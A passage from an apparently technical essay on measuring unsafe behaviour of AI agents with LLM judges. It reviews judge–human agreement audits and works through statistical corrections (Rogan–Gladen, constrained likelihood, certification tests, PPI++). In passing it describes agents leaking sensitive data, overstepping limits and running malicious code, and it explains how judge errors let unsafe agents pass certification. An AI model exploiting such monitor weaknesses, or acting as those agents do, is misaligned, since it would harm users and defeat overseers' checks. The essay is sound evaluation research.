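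No judge could have scored above 90% on that measure, because the two students disagreed on 32 runs and any verdict on those runs matches only one of them. Matching both students on the other 128 runs would bring the total to 288 matches out of 320. GPT-5.4 matched them on 109 of those 128 runs, or 85.2%, which is a fairer measure of the judge, although it leaves out the borderline cases.

Some of the 19 remaining mismatches may be the students' mistakes. Each student spent two hours on the task, or about 90 seconds per run if the pairs divided the runs equally. They had only a concise statement of the safety boundary, while the judge had the full criteria for each scenario. Jia and colleagues do not break the mismatches down, so readers can't tell whether the benchmark's unsafe rates, which average 47.1%, are too high or too low. If all 19 were judge errors in the same direction, the rate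 on the agreed runs would be off by 15 points.

*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, the newest judge in this group of audits, to grade conversations about everyday tasks. These conversations include images and are not agent runs, but the danger still depends on earlier steps, as it does in agent runs. In one case, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to use the board for a cold tomato dish. The judge receives the whole conversation and a note describing the hazard. Its safety verdict matched the human one in 269 of 300 randomly chosen conversations (89.7%).

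This paper also does not report misses and false flags separately. The judge labelled about 43% of conversations across all 16 models unsafe. If it flagged the same share of the sample, the 31 mismatches imply a sensitivity of at least 0.80 and a specificity of at least 0.85.

The real figures could be lower, because the reviewers went back over the cases where they disagreed with the judge. The paper does not say whether they could see the judge's reasons, which may have changed some of their minds if they could. Opus 5.5 also graded its own conversations and came first, with 92.7% safe against 92.5% for GPT-6 Sol. An overall agreement of 89.7% is too low to support a ranking based on a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

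### Which way the errors go

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied whether office agents leak sensitive information when they write messages based on emails, chats and documents. GPT-5.2 judged whether each sensitive item ended up in the agent's message. It matched the majority verdict of three company employees on 88.0% of items. Of the 43 mismatches, 38 were leaks that the majority saw and GPT-5.2 missed.

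Those numbers do not quite fit together. The sample seems to contain about 100 items, and 12% of 100 is 12, not 43. The judge disagreed with the three employees individually on 9%, 17% and 17% of items, which adds up to 43 mismatches in 300 comparisons, so the paper probably pooled the mismatches from all three.

On either reading, the judge substantially undercounted leaks. It missed 38 and falsely flagged 5, a net undercount of 33. That is 11% of 300 comparisons, or 9% of the total if the 43 errors are really 12% of a larger sample. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage rates are lower bounds and suggest that the true rates may be modestly higher. But the rates they report for nine models range from 6% to 27%, so if the sample is typical, adding 9 to 11 points would more than double the lowest rate.

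The paper does not give the number of items that leaked, so the judge's exact sensitivity is unknown. Even if the judge flagged 27% of the sampled items, as it did for the leakiest model, it would have caught only about two thirds of the leaks. At a lower flag rate, it would have caught a smaller share.

An older judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, made the opposite mistake in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which compares agents' responses with and without access to stored memory. One annotator checked 855 pairs of responses, and the paper reports the full counts.

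| Responses | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unsafe according to the annotator | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| With memory | 0.99 | 0.83 | 20.7% | 33.6% |

The judge missed almost no unsafe responses, but it wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses without memory and 17% with it. Memory raised the unsafe rate by 11 percentage points according to the annotator's labels and by 20 according to the judge's, so the judge's labels showed the correct direction of the effect but nearly doubled its size. The paper correctly describes its reported violation rate as an upper bound, but it does not warn readers that the comparison is also distorted. The human labels came from a single annotator, so there is no check on how repeatable they are.

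Errors in both directions can also cancel out. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tests coding agents on software repositories that contain malicious material, and its judge decides whether the agent warned the user. People and the judge each found warnings in 20 of 192 records (10.4%), but the judge had missed three real warnings and reported three that were not there.

The paper presents this exact match as its most important validation result, but the match depends on how common warnings happened to be in the records. If half of the records had contained a warning, a judge with the same error rates would have reported 43%. The warning rate also doesn't measure safe behaviour, since an agent could warn the user and still run the malicious code.

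### What counts as agreement

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge checks each run against a list of criteria. It agreed with the human annotator on 99.3% of criteria but only 91.7% of whole runs. A dozen criteria per run would be enough to produce that gap if the errors were independent. An unsafe rate usually counts runs, so the run-level figure is the relevant one.

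Most of the disagreements in that study were about interpretation rather than fact. In one example, the judge decided that an agent had handled sensitive data safely because it had never opened the data. A reader could reasonably call that safe, or call it a failed task that tested nothing. Settling such a case would take a clearer rule rather than more labels.

*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports that human and automatic scores for the risk of an agent's tool use were within one point of each other in 96.7% of comparisons. This figure does not show how often the judge gets the safe-or-unsafe verdict right, because the scale runs only from 0 to 3 and a run passes with a score of 2 or more. If a person gives a run 1 and the judge gives it 2, the scores are within one point but the verdicts are opposite. A judge that gave every run a 2 would be within one point of every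 human score except 0.

Cohen's kappa (κ) avoids some of these problems but can mislead when violations are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) examines coding agents that overstep the limits set for them. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, κ was 0.85 for violations that involve reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two other kinds. According to the paper, these violations were so rare that a few disagreements pulled κ down, even though raw agreement was high.

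This explanation is right about the arithmetic but too favourable to the judge. Suppose people flag one run in 100 and the judge flags a different one. They agree on 98 runs and κ is −0.01, but the judge has missed the only violation. Whenever κ is zero or below, Youden's J is too, so on those samples the judge's flags carried no useful information about which runs contained violations. With so few violations, the result may be bad luck, but it provides no evidence that the judge can detect them. Most of the disagreements were on runs with very long logs, and the paper suggests that the judges lost track of what the agent had used during the run.

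### Newer judges, less detail

The table compares the main audits. Where a paper does not report misses and false flags separately, the table gives the rough limits worked out above.

| Audit | Judge | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 90.1% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86.7% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
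| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2% | 0.95 or more | 0.90 or more |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | probably two thirds or less | unknown |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | unknown | unknown |
| Deng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.7% | 0.80 or more | 0.85 or more |

Five of the six agreement figures lie between 85% and 91%, but the judges behind them include some that raise too many alarms and one that misses many leaks. An evaluator who knows only that a judge agrees with people 88% of the time cannot tell whether to adjust the reported rate up or down. Knowing the judge's size or age does not settle this either. In Gao's audit alone, the classifier reported too much harm and the three prompted models reported too little on the same responses.

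Exact error rates are available mainly for small or older judges. Gao chose open models that anyone could run for free and left closed frontier judges to future work. Schwinn and colleagues excluded proprietary models partly because submitting harmful material to them often led to account suspensions. The audits of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 collected the labels needed to calculate sensitivity and specificity, but the papers report neither. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* reports similar figures for GPT-4o, giving precision and recall for each category of task.

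These audits are also a poor guide to rare behaviour. In those that give enough figures to tell, 10% to 72% of the cases were unsafe. To measure a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs, the evaluator needs a very precise estimate of the judge's specificity, which takes many safe cases. Among audits that give full counts and did not first filter the cases with another judge, the largest set of safe cases is the 772 safe responses without memory in *Remembering More, Risking More*. Based on that set, Claude Sonnet 3.5's specificity is between about 0.94 and 0.97. At a true unsafe rate of 2%, false flags would then add about 3 to 6 points to the reported rate. That 3-point uncertainty is larger than the rate the evaluator wants to measure.

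## Correcting the rate with the judge's sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists face the same problem with screening tests, which miss some sick people and wrongly flag some healthy ones, so the share of positive tests differs from the share of people who have the disease. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* that needs only the share of positive tests and the test's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges, together with a confidence interval that allows for errors in all three numbers.

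### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A judge's flag rate is p = θJ + (1 − specificity). Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

In the example, this is (0.066 + 0.95 − 1)/0.80 = 0.016/0.80, or 2%, which is the true unsafe rate. The numerator subtracts the 5% of runs that the judge would flag if the agent were perfectly safe. This leaves 1.6%, which is below the true rate mainly because the judge misses some unsafe runs. Dividing by J corrects the shortfall.

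The correction works only if J is positive. If J is close to zero, the formula divides one small, uncertain number by another, so it can return almost any value.

The labelled subset can contain a different share of unsafe runs from the full evaluation, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on that share. Lee and colleagues simulated an evaluation with a true rate of 50% and varied the rate in the labelled subset from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout. Prediction-powered inference, the subject of the next section, became biased when the two rates differed.

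The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in response length, style or prompt type could break this assumption. A later section covers what happens when evaluators reuse error rates for another agent.

The correction is unbiased when the judge's true sensitivity and specificity are known. Estimating them introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the labelled subset grows. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both q, checked on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, the corrected rate is less biased than the raw one once there are more than about 2q/(2q − 1)² labels. This threshold is 30 labels for a poor judge with q = 0.60, and lower for a better one. Chance error is much harder to remove than this bias.

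### Why the standard error doubles

Suppose people label another 200 runs, chosen at random, and find the expected 4 unsafe and 196 safe. The evaluator estimates sensitivity from the 4 unsafe runs and specificity from the 196 safe ones. Lee and colleagues calculate the standard error of the corrected rate using the delta method, which is based on how much a small error in each input would change the result.

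- If the flag rate is one point too high, the corrected rate is 1/J points too high. In the example, that is 1.25 points.
- If the estimated specificity is one point too high, the corrected rate is (1 − θ)/J points too high, or 1.23 points.
- If the estimated sensitivity is one point too high, the corrected rate is θ/J points too low, or 0.025 points.

There are 49 safe runs for every unsafe one, so an error in specificity shifts the corrected rate 49 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

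Each input is a proportion, and the variance of an estimated proportion x from k cases is x(1 − x)/k. Multiplying each variance by the square of its effect and adding the three gives the variance of the corrected rate:

Var = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of runs used for the flag rate, m₀ is the number of labelled safe runs and m₁ is the number of labelled unsafe runs. The formula assumes that the labelled runs are separate from the n runs. The table gives the example's three terms before division by J².

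| Source of uncertainty | Cases | Term | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 10,000 | 0.000006 | 2.4% |
| Specificity | 196 | 0.000233 | 92.5% |
| Sensitivity | 4 | 0.000013 | 5.1% |

The terms add up to 0.000252. Dividing by 0.64 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, as large as the unsafe rate. The evaluator could instead ignore the judge and report that 4 of the 200 labelled runs were unsafe. That estimate is also 2%, but its standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/200), or 1.0 point. Correcting the judge's verdicts on 10,000 runs therefore gives a less certain estimate than using the 200 labelled runs alone.

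From the 196 labelled safe runs, the evaluator estimates that about 490 of the judge's 660 flags were false, with a standard error of about 150. Subtracting that estimate from 660 leaves 170 true flags, also with a standard error of about 150. An evaluator who relies on human labels alone avoids this source of error because there are no false flags to subtract.

Having the judge read an unlimited number of runs would lower the standard error only from 1.98 points to 1.96. If the evaluator knew the specificity exactly, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 points, half that of the human estimate, even with only four unsafe runs for estimating sensitivity.

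Dividing by J² increases the variance most when the judge is weak. It multiplies the variance by about 1.6 for the example judge and by 4 for a judge with J = 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's audit, with J = 0.16, the factor is about 39. The correction can remove such a judge's bias on average, but the estimate from any one study would be so noisy that it would be close to useless.

### Estimates below zero and the confidence interval

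The evaluator would expect about 10 false flags among the 196 labelled safe runs. If there were 13, the estimated false-flag rate would be 6.6%, slightly more than the overall flag rate, and the corrected unsafe rate would be just below zero. In this example, about one study in six would produce an estimate below zero.

Lee and colleagues' code replaces negative estimates with zero. This is sensible for a single published figure, but it makes the estimates too high on average. In the example, they would average about 2.2% instead of 2%, and the relative error grows as the true rate approaches zero. An evaluator averaging results over many agents or tasks should keep the negative values until after averaging.

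Very small labelled subsets cause another problem. If the judge catches all four unsafe runs, its estimated sensitivity is 1, and the formula treats that figure as certain. This would happen in just over half of the studies with four unsafe labels. To deal with it, Lee and colleagues adopt an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in a veterinary journal in 2014. It adds imaginary cases before calculating anything:

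- The labelled unsafe runs gain one flagged and one unflagged run, so 4 out of 4 becomes 5 out of 6.
- The labelled safe runs also gain one of each.
- The runs used for the flag rate gain about 1.9 of each for a 95% interval (half of 1.96²).

The evaluator then recalculates the correction and its standard error from the adjusted numbers. Writing the adjusted values with a star, the interval is:

θ* + d ± 1.96 × standard error*

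The small shift d moves the centre to allow for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates:

d = 2 × 1.96² × [ θ* × sensitivity* × (1 − sensitivity*)/m₁* − (1 − θ*) × specificity* × (1 − specificity*)/m₀* ]

Finally, the evaluator cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

Suppose the judge flagged 3 of the 4 labelled unsafe runs and 10 of the 196 safe ones. The simple correction gives an unsafe rate of 2.1%. The added cases lower the estimated sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.67 and the specificity from 0.949 to 0.944, so θ* is 1.7%. The shift adds 0.3 points and the margin is 5.3 points on each side, so the interval runs from 0% to 7.3% once the negative lower limit is set to zero.

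That range includes both a perfectly safe agent and the uncorrected flag rate of 6.6%. It correctly reflects the uncertainty when the judge and the labels are combined in this way, but the labels are more informative without the judge. They show 4 unsafe runs out of 200, which gives a standard Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5.0%.

### Simulations and tests on real judges

Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations, using the judge described earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. Each simulation had 1,000 judged cases and 200 labelled ones, 100 from each class, and they ran it 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. At all but a few of these rates, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every rate. Other combinations of error rates, and a labelled subset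 of 500, gave similar results.

This is good evidence that the interval works with about 100 labels of each class. It doesn't show much about whether the interval works when the labelled subset has four unsafe runs, because one verdict then changes the estimated sensitivity by 25 points.

The researchers also used Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they used a random 10% of the human votes to correct its verdicts. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

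The noise matters when evaluators rank models. The table shows how often the estimated order of the six models exactly matched the order from human votes.

| Judge | Share of votes used for correction | Raw rates | Corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models in nearly the right order, so correcting its verdicts with few labels mostly added random error. An evaluator who needs only a ranking, and has good reason to think the judge makes similar errors on every model, may do better without the correction.

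The same method extends to judges that use severity scores. The evaluator estimates the chance of each possible verdict for each true category, instead of one sensitivity and one specificity. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers in six categories, from strong reject to strong accept, with a judge that favoured the middle of the scale. The judge reported 312 weak accepts on average when the true number was 250, and the correction brought this down to 265. The correction helped much less with weak rejects, where the true number was 300, the judge reported 322 and the corrected figure was 280. The 200 labels used to estimate the judge's error rates had to cover six categories, so some of the estimates rested on few cases.

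### Choosing how many safe and unsafe cases to label

An evaluator can sometimes decide how many cases of each kind go into the labelled subset. For judges with sensitivity and specificity near 1, Lee and colleagues derive a ratio that makes the interval as short as possible:

m₀/m₁ ≈ ((1 − p)/p) × √((1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity))

The evaluator starts with a pilot, for instance 10 safe and 10 unsafe cases, to get rough error rates. The rule then divides the remaining labels. In simulations with 200 labels, it gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

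For rare behaviour, the rule can do worse than random selection. In the example it gives a ratio of about 8 to 1.

| Split of 200 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 unsafe, 100 safe | 2.69 points |
| 22 unsafe, 178 safe (the rule) | 2.03 points |
| 4 unsafe, 196 safe (expected from random selection) | 1.98 points |
| 6 unsafe, 194 safe (the best possible) | 1.98 points |

The rule uses the flag rate in place of the unsafe rate, which is reasonable for a nearly perfect judge. Here the flag rate is more than three times the unsafe rate, so the rule selects too many unsafe cases. Even the best split barely improves on random selection, because estimating specificity takes nearly all the labels anyway.

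The pilot also takes a lot of human labelling, because nobody knows which runs are unsafe until people have read them. If 2% of runs are unsafe, finding 10 of them would mean labelling about 500 randomly chosen runs. A later section covers ways to find them with less labelling.

### When human labels alone are better

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using the same labels directly. With unlimited judge verdicts and a large random labelled subset, the correction has the lower variance if:

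θ(1 − θ) > [ (1 − θ) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + θ × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ] / J²

The left side is the variance that a single human label contributes when the evaluator uses it directly, and the right side is the equivalent for the correction. In the example, these are 0.020 and 0.077, so the correction has nearly four times the variance and about twice the standard error. More labels would reduce both variances in the same proportion, so human labels alone would still give a more precise estimate.

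The example judge would do better than human labels alone if between about 10% and 78% of runs were unsafe. If only 2% were unsafe, a judge with the same sensitivity of 0.85 would need a specificity of about 0.989 to do better. If its sensitivity and specificity were equal, both would have to be above 0.98. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal but below 0.854 can't do better than human labels alone at any unsafe rate.

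Whether the corrected rate is more precise than one estimated from human labels alone depends on how common unsafe responses are. Gao's figures for the HarmBench classifier imply that on his set, where 45% of responses were harmful, the corrected rate would have about half the variance of the human-only estimate. If 2% were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would have about ten times the variance of the human-only estimate.

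None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 and other strong judges came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between answers. People often disagree about which answer is better, which lowers every judge's measured accuracy, so judges may do better on a clearly defined safety rule. But preferences are split much more evenly between the two answers than behaviour usually is between safe and unsafe, and an even split favours the correction.

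### Testing against a safety limit

A developer may only need to know whether the unsafe rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build a statistical test for this from the same relationship between the flag rate and the unsafe rate. The test starts by assuming that the unsafe rate is at or above the limit and certifies the model only if the evidence makes that implausible. The developer chooses an acceptable chance of wrongly certifying a model, usually 5%. The test's power is its chance of certifying a model whose unsafe rate is below the limit.

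The test first converts the limit on the unsafe rate, α, into a limit on the flag rate:

α′ = αJ + (1 − specificity)

For the example judge and a limit of 5%, α′ is 9%. Comparing the flag rate with 5% directly would reject many agents that are safe enough.

The test then subtracts a margin for chance error. For a 5% risk of wrong certification, the margin is 1.645 times the square root of:

α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀

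With 10,000 judged runs and 200 human labels (4 unsafe and 196 safe), the margin is 2.9 points, which leaves a cut-off of 6.1%. The agent's flag rate is 6.6%, so it fails the test even though its true unsafe rate is 2%. It would pass a test that uses only the human labels, because 2% of those labels are unsafe and the cut-off is 2.5%.

The test would certify this agent about 39% of the time with the judge and 68% of the time with human labels alone, according to Feng and colleagues' large-sample formulas. These figures are approximate because there are only four unsafe labels, but the difference is large. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 8.5% and the test would almost always certify the agent. Feng and colleagues call the power lost by having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap".

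The judge's verdict on a single labelled run can change whether the agent passes. Suppose again that the judge flagged 10 of the 196 labelled safe runs. If it caught three of the four unsafe runs, the cut-off would be 5.5% and the agent would fail, but if it caught all four, the cut-off would be 7.3% and the agent would pass.

Feng and colleagues' theorem gives a weaker guarantee against wrong certification than they suggest when they describe the risk as "strictly controlled" at the chosen level. It limits the risk to that level plus terms inversely proportional to the square roots of the numbers of judged runs, labelled unsafe runs and labelled safe runs. With four unsafe labels, one of those terms is half of an unspecified constant, so the theorem gives no useful limit. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may not hold when failures are rare or labelled subsets are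 extremely small, and suggest exact methods for those cases.

The guarantee also depends on the judge's error rates being the same on the labelled and judged runs. Suppose specificity is 0.95 on the labelled runs but 0.98 on the judged ones. An agent with a true unsafe rate of 5% would then have a flag rate of about 6.2%, very close to the cut-off, so the test would wrongly certify it about half the time. Wrong certification becomes more likely when the judge raises fewer false flags than the evaluator expects, because the test then counts some correct flags as false ones.

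The test mostly behaved as the theory predicts in experiments. In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, it kept wrong certifications near 5% and, when the judge was good, had more power than a test using only human labels. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern on two collections of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech, where a failure was a comment that a small language model had misclassified. They also found it on SafeRLHF, where Llama models judged whether Alpaca-7B's responses were unsafe.

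On Jigsaw, combining several judge prompts gave higher sensitivity and fewer false flags than either of two single prompts, and therefore more statistical power. An evaluator who tries several prompts has to compare them on separate labelled data, because choosing the prompt that scores best on the calibration labels can raise the risk of wrong certification.

Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power than Feng and colleagues' test, especially with poor judges. The researchers argue that their test is still worth using because it shows how good the judge is and helps developers choose one. That is a weak reason to accept lower power, since a developer can calculate sensitivity and specificity from the same labels and then use the more powerful test.

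### Adding assumed limits on the judge's errors

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, but finding 4 unsafe runs in a random sample of 200 is also direct evidence about the unsafe rate.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use all the evidence at once. Each labelled run falls into one of four groups, and the probability of each group follows from θ, sensitivity and specificity:

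| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | θ × sensitivity | θ × (1 − sensitivity) |
| Safe | (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) | (1 − θ) × specificity |

For a run that only the judge has read, the probability of a flag is p and the probability of no flag is 1 − p. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of θ, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels and flags most probable. It starts with the estimates from the labelled subset and adjusts them in small steps until the probability stops rising.

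In the example, large-sample theory gives this estimate a standard error of about 0.9 points, slightly lower than that of human labels alone and less than half that of the Rogan–Gladen correction. In Shen and colleagues' simulations, maximum likelihood performed about as well as PPI++, a refined form of prediction-powered inference, and the Rogan–Gladen correction had substantially larger errors than either. These results are a strong argument against using the Rogan–Gladen correction on its own when the labelled subset is random.

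The constrained version searches only within ranges of sensitivity and specificity that the evaluator assumes in advance, perhaps from earlier tests of the same judge. In simulations, it had the smallest average squared error of any method that did not require the exact error rates. Its advantage was greatest when the ranges were narrow, human labels were few or the judge was poor.

Shen and colleagues also tested misplaced ranges, using 50 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. Narrow ranges centred far from the true error rates made the method as inaccurate as PPI++ or worse. Wider ranges reduced this loss of accuracy but also reduced the method's advantage.

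When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity causes a large relative error in the estimated rate. Suppose an evaluator assumes that the example judge's specificity is at least 0.96, when it is really 0.95. False flags can then explain at most 4 percentage points of the 6.6% flag rate, so the rest is attributed to unsafe runs. With a very large number of judged runs and the correct sensitivity, the estimate would be about 3.2% instead of the true rate of 2%. If the evaluator assumed a specificity of at most 0.94, the estimate would be about 0.8%. More judge verdicts would not correct either error, because the search only considers specificities within the assumed range.

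The paper's main test on real data was easier. On Jigsaw, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.939 and wrongly flagged 5.3% of the cases that were not failures. Shen and colleagues centred the assumed ranges on the same judge's results for the Hate Speech collection, where its sensitivity was 0.948 and it wrongly flagged 6.3%. Constrained maximum likelihood again had the smallest error. This shows that the method can benefit from a closely related dataset, but the judge's error rates happened to be nearly the same on these two.

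An assumed range wide enough to be sure of containing the true specificity may add little. In the example, 196 safe labels already determine the specificity to within about 3 points, so assuming a range of plus or minus 5 points would rarely change the result. A range of plus or minus 1 point would help a lot, but the evaluator would have to know the specificity almost exactly, and published audits are rarely that precise.

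## Correcting the rate with prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction is imprecise mainly because the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates and then divide by J. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids both steps. The evaluator subtracts the judge's flag rate from the human unsafe rate on a random labelled subset, then adds the difference to the overall flag rate.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for fields such as astronomy and proteomics, where a machine-learning system can predict a measurement easily but imperfectly. The method's confidence intervals need no assumptions about that system. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) was an early application to AI evaluation. It used a small set of human labels to measure and correct the bias of AI-generated ones.

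### Adding the average gap

In the sample from the previous section, the judge flags 660 of 10,000 runs. People label another 200 runs, chosen at random, and find 4 unsafe. The judge flags 3 of those 4 and 10 of the 196 safe runs.

- The flag rate on the 10,000 runs is 6.6%.
- On the labelled runs, the human unsafe rate is 2.0% and the judge's flag rate is 13/200, or 6.5%. The gap is −4.5 points.
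- Adding the gap to the flag rate gives 2.1%.

With Z = 1 for an unsafe run and Ẑ = 1 for a flagged one, the estimate is:

flag rate on all judged runs + average of (Z − Ẑ) over the labelled runs

This estimate is unbiased. Over repeated studies, the flag rate averages p. On a randomly chosen labelled run, Z averages θ and Ẑ averages p, so the gap Z − Ẑ averages θ − p. The flag rate plus the average gap therefore averages p + (θ − p) = θ.

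The proof does not depend on the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so it holds for any judge, including one that flags runs at random or gets every verdict wrong. A bad judge makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

The proof requires the labelled runs to be a random sample of the runs under evaluation. If an evaluator deliberately labels 50 unsafe runs and 150 safe ones, 25% of the labelled runs are unsafe. That is the example judge's crossing point, so the judge also flags 25% of them on average. The gap is then zero, and PPI returns the uncorrected 6.6%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would handle this subset correctly, which is why Lee and colleagues found it unbiased in simulations where PPI was not. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) plots its simulations of non-random labelling separately for the same reason. The next section covers designs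 that label some runs with higher, but known, probability.

The gap also changes with the unsafe rate, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. An evaluator who uses PPI therefore needs new labels for every agent.

### How much weight to give the judge

In the example, plain PPI is less precise than using the human labels alone. The gap Z − Ẑ is −1 for a false flag, 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Its variance is the share of runs on which the judge and the humans disagree, minus the square of the average gap, which is 0.052 − 0.046², or 0.050. With 200 labels, PPI therefore has a standard error of √(0.050/200), or 1.58 percentage points, against 0.99 for the human labels alone. The human labels vary less than the gap because only 2% of runs are unsafe, while the judge and the humans disagree on 5.2%.

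Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

human unsafe rate on the labelled runs + λ × (flag rate on all judged runs − flag rate on the labelled runs)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. The two flag rates in the bracket have the same average, so their difference averages zero. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, this keeps the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

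With m labels and a very large number of judge verdicts, the variance is:

[ θ(1 − θ) − 2λθ(1 − θ)J + λ²p(1 − p) ] / m

This is a parabola in λ. Its lowest point is at:

λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

In the example, this is 0.0157/0.0616, or about 0.25. If the number of judged runs, n, is not much larger than m, the evaluator multiplies λ by n/(n + m), which is 0.98 here.

The best λ also equals precision minus the miss share. A flagged run has a 25.8% chance of being unsafe and an unflagged run 0.3%, so a flag raises the chance by about 25 points. If the 10,000 runs contain more flags than the labelled subset would suggest, each extra flag should add about a quarter of an unsafe run to the estimated count. Plain PPI adds a whole one, which brings in three or four times too much noise from the flags.

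| Method | Standard error, 10,000 judged runs | Standard error, unlimited judged runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.99 points | 0.99 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 1.60 points | 1.58 points |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.25) | 0.89 points | 0.88 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.98 points | 1.96 points |

The estimate's variance is a parabola in λ, symmetric about the best λ, so plain PPI (λ = 1) has lower variance than using human labels alone (λ = 0) only if the best λ is above one half. For rare behaviour, this roughly means that more than half of the judge's flags must be correct.

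In Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic's tests on real data, plain PPI sometimes gave narrower intervals than the human labels alone and sometimes wider ones. To estimate what share of nearby galaxies are spirals, they used an image classifier's predictions for over a million galaxies. The classifier was so accurate that PPI and PPI++ gave almost the same intervals, which were much narrower than those from the human labels alone. To estimate deforestation in the Amazon, they had only 1,596 regions in total. When they put many of these in the labelled set, plain PPI gave wider intervals than the labels alone, and PPI++ gave narrower intervals than either.

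### Why the gain is small

With the best λ and unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ gives the same precision as multiplying the number of human labels by:

1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.20, so the judge's verdicts explain only a fifth of the variation in the human labels. The multiplier is about 1.25, which means that 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts on 10,000 runs give about the same precision as 250 human labels alone.

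Even this is slightly optimistic, because the formula treats λ as known. In practice the evaluator estimates it from the labels:

λ = covariance of Z and Ẑ on the labelled runs / [ (1 + m/n) × variance of Ẑ on all runs ]

In the sample above, this gives 0.22. It would be 0.30 if the judge had caught all four unsafe runs instead of three, and 0.14 if it had caught two. Only about 13 of the 200 runs are flagged, and a calculation that allows for this gives a standard error of about 0.91 points, so the gain is closer to 18% than 25%.

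Extra judge verdicts soon stop helping. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) measured how many of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant, using 30 queries labelled by humans and 60,000 labelled by an AI judge. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, adding its labels cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, as if there were about 48 human-labelled queries instead of 30. Using only 3,000 of the judge-labelled queries, or 100 for each human-labelled query, gave nearly the same standard error.

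Divekar's 60,000 Sonnet judgements cost $946, or about $50 for each extra label they were worth. If the cost per query was constant, 3,000 judgements would have cost about $47, or under $3 per extra label. Claude 3 Haiku's 60,000 judgements cost $79 and were worth about 10 extra labels.

An evaluator who plans to use PPI++ should choose the judge with the highest ρ² at the expected unsafe rate, which may not be the one with the highest J. A stricter judge that catches half of the unsafe runs and wrongly flags one safe run in 500 has a J of 0.50, well below the example judge's 0.80. But at a true rate of 2%, its ρ² is 0.41, so 200 labels would give about the same precision as 340 labels without the judge.

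### The efficient estimator

An earlier section divided the unsafe rate into flagged and unflagged parts:

θ = p × precision + (1 − p) × miss share

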